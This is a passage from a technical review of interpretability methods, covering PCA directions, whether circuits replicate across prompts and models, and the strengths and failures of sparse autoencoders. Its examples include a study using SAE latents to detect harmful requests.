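The researchers usually knew which contrast they wanted and chose their data to match, such as positive and negative adjectives, true and false statements, or a list of roles. When they didn't, as with the calendar circles, they took candidates from SAE latents. PCA alone rarely found a property that nobody had built into the data. The Assistant axis comes close, because the researchers chose the roles but not their order along the component.

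These studies also removed competing variation before running PCA. Tigges and colleagues used only adjectives, Marks and Tegmark used simple statements and read the activations at the full stop, and the studies of counting and personas averaged over many texts. Their readable first components are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a few extreme tokens can dominate PCA on general text.

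In the language models, the readable features were in the residual stream, as was the position direction in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Spurious directions are less likely there than inside an MLP layer.

The most convincing studies tested the direction on inputs unlike those used to find it. Directions found using template reviews changed answers about real reviews, and directions found using statements about cities changed answers about Spanish words. The targeted change to Claude's character count is less convincing in this respect because it used a single prompt.

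PCA was seldom the best way to choose the final direction, even in these cases. It worked well for showing that a distinction dominated the prepared data, but a difference of averages or a fitted subspace then usually gave a better direction to intervene on. We don't know how often the approach works, because researchers rarely publish attempts that found nothing.

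## Do the findings hold on other prompts and in other models?

Many of these successes come from a narrow set of prompts, and some from a single model. Like a single pair of prompts, a narrow set can't separate properties that always change together or reveal a property that never changes.

### What a template can hide

Suppose every prompt in an IOI dataset has the form "When Mary and John went to the store ...", with various names filled in. The recipient is always named first and the giver second. A direction that changes the model's answer might then encode name order ("copy the first name"), grammatical role ("copy the name that isn't the giver") or how often each name appears. Other prompts can distinguish these possibilities. The right answer to all four prompts below is "Mary".

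| Prompt | First name | Least frequent name | Name that isn't the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary … Mary was happy. John gave | John | Tie | Mary |
| John and Mary … Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench. John gave | John | John | Mary |

The rules all give the same answer on the top prompt. Many IOI datasets, such as the one in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), mix the two name orders equally, which rules out "copy the first name", but the recipient's name still appears only once in each prompt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the bottom two kinds of prompt, which repeat the recipient's name. A circuit that only suppresses the most repeated name should favour neither name on the third prompt and should answer "John" on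 the fourth.

Mixing templates creates another problem if the model handles them differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. For each attention head, they looked for a small set of signals from earlier components that make the head attend where it does. They removed the most important signals one by one until the head's attention fell below a threshold, then did the same for the components that sent those signals.

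In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered by the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M by smaller differences in wording. The same heads often received different signals in different clusters, so a circuit averaged over all the prompts might not describe how the model handles any of them. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

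### A BERT neuron that changed its meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about relying on one dataset. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

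Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The researchers attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupied its own region of the space, and similar sentences lay close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from a single small neighbourhood and resemble one another. In a different collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood.

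The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of BERT's final-layer output, not a neuron inside an MLP. There was no strong reason to expect these coordinates to do better than random directions, so the experiment is weak evidence about MLP neurons. The warning about datasets still applies to any direction, including a principal component.

Some directions had a more consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23–30% of word–neuron pairs showed this pattern, but only 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

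### Different wording, different circuits

Testing a circuit on new prompts is more informative than reading top examples because researchers can measure whether the circuit still produces the right answer. In the studies below, a circuit is a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. To test a circuit, researchers let its edges respond to the clean prompt and set all other edges to their values from a corrupted prompt.

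In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They searched for a circuit separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, then measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

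In an appendix, the researchers test whether two of these circuits can replace each other. One circuit is for prompts like "The senators like to watch television shows and", which should be followed by a plural verb. The other is for prompts like "The teachers the parent", which should be followed by a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent knows are strict". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, or 13% of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 18. The scores below are the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one.

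| Prompt | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The "teachers" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt. The "senators" circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the "teachers" prompt, which Wu and colleagues interpret as pushing the answer in the opposite direction. (They describe the intended verb as plural in both cases, although their own list of templates makes it singular in the second.)

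The table doesn't establish a reversal. The edges outside the circuit took their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The score could therefore be negative just because the "senators" circuit failed to pass on the change from "parents" to "parent". Telling a failure from a reversal requires the score on the corrupted prompt, which the comparison omits. The comparison also uses only a single pair, chosen as an illustration.

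Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Using a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, didn't solve the problem. On the task of choosing the right closing quotation mark in computer code, circuits for different prompt templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense model.

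### Different circuits, same function

Circuits that overlap little can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model then had to produce the sixth word.

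They divided the words into four frequency bands and added a condition that mixed all four. They drew three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. They then found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366. But circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency. Circuits worked about as well on another sample from their own band as on the original sample.

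To test the remaining difference, the researchers started with only the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added those that appeared in just one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges specialised for one condition should have helped much less on the others. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered about 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

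In the same model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger; they contained most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry didn't appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where edges specific to one frequency band were 94–99% as helpful on the other bands.

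To check that their method didn't always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers, which differed only in their random seed, to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Seven learned to do both. In six of those, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

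In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two sets of results are compatible. Wu and colleagues changed the grammatical structure of the prompts, which might well require a different computation. The next verb agrees with the first noun in "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the second in "The teachers the parent". Makou and colleagues changed only which words the model had to copy.

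The conclusions are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues infer different mechanisms mostly from low overlap between circuits, an inference that the frequency experiment shows is unreliable. But sampling noise probably doesn't explain their two groups of agreement templates, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially. That pattern looks more like the one in the transformers with two rules than the one in the frequency bands, where the gap in overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03.

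Researchers still need to test every template's circuit on every other template. Even if the circuits transferred, that wouldn't show that the model does the same computation on each template, because Franco and colleagues found the same heads carrying different signals on different templates.

### The same task in different models

Circuits may be fairly stable within one model family. According to Makou and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for IOI and sequence continuation across 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the components changed but the algorithms remained stable.

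That study compared circuits by their heads rather than their edges, which can make the circuits look more complete and more alike than they are. When Makou and colleagues kept every output of the components in their shared circuit, instead of only the selected edges, the circuit's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Circuits with matching heads can therefore still differ in how those heads connect.

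The differences look larger across model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) searched for the familiar types of IOI head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B (which uses a different subset of its MLP weights for each token). Xu selected heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. Previous-token heads attend to the token immediately before the current one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

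| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name Mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that each model relies mainly on a different type of head, but some of the contrast between models may come from redundancy and the choice of metric. Ablating Pythia's Name Movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but ablating them together with the S-Inhibition heads moved the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads hardly affected accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The 17-point drop in accuracy from ablating OLMo's Name Movers isn't clearly meaningful, because ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.

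In the study's baseline test, Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also describes the model as nearly perfect, so something probably went wrong in Xu's GPT-2 test. The three larger models preferred the right name almost every time, so their results may be sound, but they need replication.

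The signals are also more readable in some models than in others. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe IOI signals from the texts that activated them most strongly, then tested whether each description could be used to distinguish those texts from random ones. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing only required doing better than chance, so these figures probably overstate how many signals a person would find clear.

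### Directions that survive rewording

A direction can transfer across templates even if the circuits differ. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors, which are directions that should make a model perform a task without examples when added to its activations on a new prompt. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average activation after prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average after prompts without them.

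The study covered 12 simple tasks with eight templates each, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These are some of the results for the base Llama model:

| Task | Accuracy on the same template | Accuracy on other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Antonym | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

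Transfer worked about as well between different prompt styles, such as a question and pseudo-code, as within one style. The accuracies may be somewhat too high because they come from the best-performing layer and vector strength.

Checking whether vectors from two templates point the same way would have been a poor substitute for the transfer test. Once Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine similarity between the vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy. In the base Llama model, 4,616 cases had a similarity above 0.8 but an accuracy below 0.4.

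The vectors' accuracy also depended on the model. On the task of naming a thing's category, it was 0.90 in the base Gemma model and 0.09 in the base Llama model.

Nadaf then patched the residual stream between runs that used vectors from different templates. For easy tasks such as forming plurals, patching at particular layers fully recovered accuracy in most of the models. Average recovery across all layers and cases was 0.28 and 0.30 in the two Llama models, and 0.21 and 0.10 in the two Gemma models. Nadaf suggests that the vectors act at discrete layers in Llama but spread their effect over many layers in Gemma.

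Those averages can't support that conclusion, because full recovery at one layer out of ten and none at the others gives the same average as a recovery of 0.1 at every layer. The median recovery in both Gemma models was zero, so patching had no effect in at least half of the cases and layers, which doesn't look like an effect spread evenly across the network. A plot of recovery by layer for each task would be a better test.

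### Patching between models

A direction copied from one model to another may not mean the same thing in the second. Even two models with the same architecture may use different axes for the same information, because each starts from different random weights. One solution is to compare the models' behaviour, as Lu and colleagues did when they compared the order of roles along each model's Assistant axis. Another is to learn how the two models' activation spaces correspond.

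Model stitching learns a matrix that converts one model's activations into a form that another model's later layers can use. But successful stitching is weak evidence that the two models work alike. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) notes that researchers have stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. The matrix can also use directions that the first model ignores.

Grant instead extends DAS to pairs of models. The method learns one transformation for each model, Q₁ and Q₂, which rotates and rescales its activations. If h₁ is the activation that receives the patch and h₂ is the one from the other model, then

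patched h₁ = Q₁⁻¹ [(I − D) Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂]

The matrix D selects the coordinates to replace, and I − D keeps the rest. The patched model then continues from this mixture, and the test is whether its output changes as it should. Unlike stitching, the method requires patches to work within each model and in both directions between the models.

Grant used it to show that recurrent networks can represent numbers differently depending on the counting task they learned. As with DAS, a successful patch could still work through a dormant pathway, here in the model receiving the patch.

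### What replication can rule out

If a direction still works with new templates and names, its effect doesn't depend on the exact wording researchers used to find it. If the same procedure also works in a second model family, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or tokenizer.

Testing on other prompts and in other models won't reveal a confound that appears in every template. For example, a direction that tracks how probable text is could be mistaken for a truth direction in many models. Spurious directions like the one in GPT-2's MLP layer could also appear in a second model, because they can arise from the architecture alone. A clean result in one model doesn't show that a result in another will be clean, since the share of DAS successes that used a planted pathway differed widely between models.

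A finding that fails to replicate in a second model may still be true of the first, because the second may perform the task in another way. One of the seven transformers in Makou and colleagues' control learned both rules but didn't pass the test for separate components, although it had the same architecture and training task as the six that did.

### A workable design

Suppose that a researcher has a candidate direction for the position of the repeated name in IOI. A reasonable set of tests would be:

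1. **Templates.** Write at least six, each with both name orders, and include some that repeat the recipient's name. Use half of them to find the direction and keep the rest for testing.
2. **Names.** Use different names and objects in the test prompts, so that the direction can't depend on particular words.
3. **Repeated searches.** Find the direction again from several samples of prompts and, for methods such as DAS and sparse autoencoders, from several random seeds. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three samples for circuits, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
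4. **Transfer.** Test the direction from each template on every other template. Report the whole table, because an average can hide a template on which the direction fails. Include the scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, so that readers can tell a failed patch from a reversed answer.
5. **Unrelated text.** Read the strongest examples from several collections, mixed with examples for random directions, without knowing which are which. Then change the direction on ordinary text and check that the model's other predictions stay about the same.
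6. **Other models.** Repeat the procedure in a second model family and, where they exist, in copies of one model trained from different seeds. Fix the rule for choosing the layer and the strength of the intervention in advance.

The position signal should reverse when the names swap places and stay the same when different names fill the same places. It should also have little effect on text with no repeated names. If it passes these tests in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia, the researcher can still claim to have found a feature of GPT-2 small.

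These tests take only a few runs per prompt for a single direction, but much more compute for whole circuits. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

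## Do sparse autoencoders find what patching and PCA miss?

Patching tests candidate features that a researcher must supply, and PCA can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to address both limitations. An SAE produces thousands or millions of candidate directions from activations on ordinary text, without needing a list of concepts to look for.

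### How an SAE works

An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, c, and a decoder uses that list to build an approximate copy of the activation, ĥ:

c = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … + b′

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each c is the strength of one latent, and each d is the direction that the latent adds to the copy. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, often 8 to 64 times as many. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

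|h − ĥ|² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is an L1 sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. The directions are usually fixed at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, lowering the strengths reduces the penalty even when the same latents stay active. If one latent reconstructs an activation of length 1 with strength c, training minimises (1 − c)² + λc, which gives c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent reconstructs only 90% of the activation. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This gives every token the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the text. The BatchTopK variant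 instead selects the largest strengths across a batch of tokens.

### Recovering two overlapping features

In the earlier example, "legal" and "French" lay 60 degrees apart, each was active on 5% of inputs, and PCA returned the direction midway between them. But 97% of inputs with at least one active feature have only one. If the features vary in strength, nearly all of these inputs' activations lie along two rays from the origin, one for each feature.

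Suppose we compare a dictionary containing the two feature directions with one containing the principal components. The second needs three entries (right, up and down), because an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but they differ in the total strength that the penalty counts:

| Active features | Feature directions | Principal components |
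|---|---|---|
| Legal only | 1 | 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 |
| French only | 1 | 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 |
| Both | 2 | 1.73 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.100 | 0.134 |

The sparsity penalty is on average a third higher for the principal components than for the true features. It is lower for the principal components only when both features are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. The penalty therefore favours the true features, although the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error.

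The encoder still has to separate the features. A legal text gives a reading of 1 along the legal direction but also 0.5 along the French one. The encoder can avoid this false reading by measuring "French" along a direction perpendicular to "legal". When there are more features than dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all the others, so the encoder also needs negative biases to suppress small readings.

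Having more features than dimensions also makes some activations ambiguous. If a third feature pointed along the horizontal axis, the activation (0.87, 0) could mean that this feature was active at strength 0.87, or that "legal" and "French" were both active at half strength. SAE training favours the explanation with one feature, which is usually right if features seldom occur together. Bricken and colleagues compare this to compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a shorter one and is possible only when most of the numbers are zero.

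The method therefore needs features that are linear and rarely active together. Each feature must also be common and strong enough to affect the reconstruction loss, and the dictionary needs enough latents to represent them all. But a dictionary with too many latents can reach a lower loss without matching the features. In the two-feature example, a third latent for texts that are both legal and French could reduce the penalty on those texts from 2 to 1.73. Its direction would be the midpoint that PCA returned.

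### The early evidence

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe it from texts that activated it strongly, then measured how well GPT-3.5 could use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. On average, latents scored higher than principal components, random directions, single coordinates of the stream, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are as statistically independent as possible.

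The SAE's advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well as the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE improved little on the alternatives in the last layer. Individual scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as readable as larger ones, which suggests that sparsity contributed more to readability than size did.

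Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found no value that was a natural choice. Reconstruction got worse as sparsity increased, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which started from a different random seed, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original latent.

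This latent does well on two of the tests for an interpretable feature, because its description predicts both its activity and its effect. But the researchers chose it partly because Arabic script is easy to define.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Making the SAEs larger had diminishing returns, because 65% of the latents in the largest never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

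### Patching latents

An SAE can supply the candidates that patching lacks. One can write any activation exactly as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, ε:

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … + b′ + ε

To patch latent i, one replaces its strength with the strength cᵢ′ from another run and leaves everything else alone:

patched h = h + (cᵢ′ − cᵢ)dᵢ

In the example, a legal text in French has the activation (1.73, 0). Setting the French latent to zero gives (0.87, 0.5), the same activation as a legal text that is not in French. Setting the first principal component to zero gives (0, 0), which erases both features.

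Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder latents with principal components on indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia-410M, patching in values from a second prompt with a different recipient. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's output equally close to its output on the second prompt. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

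*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) extends the idea to whole circuits made of latents instead of attention heads. There are far too many latents to patch one at a time, so the method estimates their effects with attribution patching. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses the same approach to study grammar across languages. These circuits inherit the weaknesses of both attribution patching and the SAE.

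The circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* also include the error terms. If an error term has a large effect, the researcher knows that the features leave out something important but can't tell what it is. The SAEs may leave out a lot. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

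### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one latent into several. The smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. This is harmless if the new latents represent meaningful subtopics, but they don't always.

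In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained SAEs on the queries of one Name Mover head in GPT-2 small. The IOI position signal has only two values, since the recipient's name comes either first or second, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning. The groups were more similar across random seeds than chance would predict, so overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation. In a toy version with two clusters of points, an SAE with many randomly placed latents had a lower loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cluster.

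Taking the difference between the average activations for the two name orders is simpler than using an SAE and works better for this feature. It gives a single direction, while the SAE splits the feature into ten pieces that someone would have to recombine.

Absorption happens when one property always implies another, as "snake" implies "begins with S". If the model represents these two properties along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, two separate latents would have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the directions needs a strength of only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower if the "snake" latent also represents the first letter. The "begins with S" latent then does not activate on "snake", and reading the texts that activate it most would not reveal the gap.

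*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this pattern in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Latents that appeared to track a first letter failed to fire on some words, while other latents carried the information and affected the model's spelling answers. Changing the SAE's size and sparsity only partly helped, and no SAE matched a linear classifier at identifying first letters. Similarly, the Arabic-script latent missed five examples of the prefix "al-", all of which activated another Arabic latent.

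To measure absorption, *SAEBench* (2025) trains a linear classifier for each first letter, finds the latents that best predict the letter, and looks for words on which those latents fail but others supply the missing information. First letters are easy to label, but researchers can't label a concept they haven't thought of, so absorption is hardest to detect where an SAE would be most useful. Absorption can also make patching results misleading, since removing the "begins with S" latent would leave intact the information that "snake" begins with S.

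### Strong and common features hide others

SAEs can also miss features that the model uses. The Name Mover head's queries contain both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues searched for latents that matched individual names. They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are on the right name with the share of that name's occurrences that activate the latent. In the best of many SAEs, 85% of recipients' names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, but the figure for repeated names never exceeded 10%.

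The recipient's name had a slightly larger effect on the size of the activation than the repeated name did, so reconstructing it reduced an SAE's error more. The researchers call this masking of the repeated name occlusion. When they artificially weakened the recipient's name in the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

SAEs can also miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The rarest feature was active on about 3 inputs in a million, and the most common on about 6 in 100. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%, nearly all of which were common.

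When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but a BatchTopK SAE found only three. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that generated them, even when its size and sparsity are correct.

### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs varied more across seeds than SAEs with the L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. But they did best on the artificial data, so SAEs that are more stable across seeds may not be better at recovering true features.

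The unstable latents may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

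Some of the variation also has a geometric explanation. In an artificial model, SAEs recovered the same small subspaces each time but divided them up differently. The circle for days of the week shows how this could happen. An SAE can cover a circle with latents at many angles, and a new seed might rotate all of them. No individual latent would then reappear, even though every SAE had found the same circle.

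### Readable latents from random networks

High readability scores don't show that a latent reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, and the researchers tested whether the description helped it pick out the tokens that activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

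The likely reason is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, so an SAE can still find sparse features in a random network that keeps different words apart, and a description such as "this token is 'serendipitous'" is easy to verify. However, latents from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while those from random models remained tied to one or a few tokens.

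Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They fixed its directions or its encoder at random values, or let the directions move only slightly during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

This is less damaging than it sounds for the SAEs whose directions could move, because those directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. One that began perpendicular to a feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Makelov and colleagues also used SAEs with completely frozen directions to edit names and positions in IOI, and these edits worked much less well than edits with learned directions. Learning the directions can therefore matter, but a general readability score may not detect the difference.

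### Harmful requests and coffee

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on requests with some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on requests with other kinds. They expected that a classifier using only a few latents would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and would therefore work better on new jailbreaks.

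A linear classifier on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

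The model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept. If so, the SAE could be working as intended, and the classifier may be combining many concepts. Either way, a method that can't supply a usable direction for harmful intent has limited practical value. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer, and had some success. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

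Other latents matched their labels less well. One labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", and one supposedly about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens. Amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at a stronger setting. Layer 18 alone had five coffee latents. The researchers wrote a list of ten words to match each one's description, but the matching latent was the most active for only two of the five lists.

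The "coffin" case is mainly a failure of labelling. The latent responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". It would be quite interpretable if it were labelled "the token 'coff'". The climate latent is harder to label well, because almost no description could apply to 97% of tokens and still be informative. Ronge and colleagues selected their examples, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

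### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a topic. On these tasks, other methods can use labelled examples or a direct instruction, while an SAE's latents contain no more information than the original activations. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to specify.

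One of their examples concerns news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selected the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned their descriptions into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model. In another example, a model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. (That study used a close relative of the SAE.)

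Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines attract readers, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the latent. A monitor that relies on a latent to detect harmful requests has no such second step, so it misses every harmful request that the latent fails to detect.

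The distinction also fits how researchers found the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the calendar circles in GPT-2 small. In both cases, latents from an SAE or a related method led them to the structure and they then used PCA to describe it, so the methods worked better together than either did alone.

But some apparent discoveries don't require an SAE. Smith and colleagues used latents to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, though they thought they could have found this in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple baselines could identify misleading correlations and poor-quality data about as well. The headline study provides evidence about headlines rather than about how a model works, because its hypotheses could be true even if the latents reflected only patterns in the text and no model used them.

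Peng and colleagues' reply is most persuasive when a latent suggests something that a researcher can check independently. It is less persuasive for safety audits that search for unknown and possibly rare behaviour. An SAE may have no latent for such behaviour even when the model represents it, because the feature could be too rare to affect the SAE's training, weaker than its neighbours, or absorbed into latents with other labels.

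## Which method does best on the same test?

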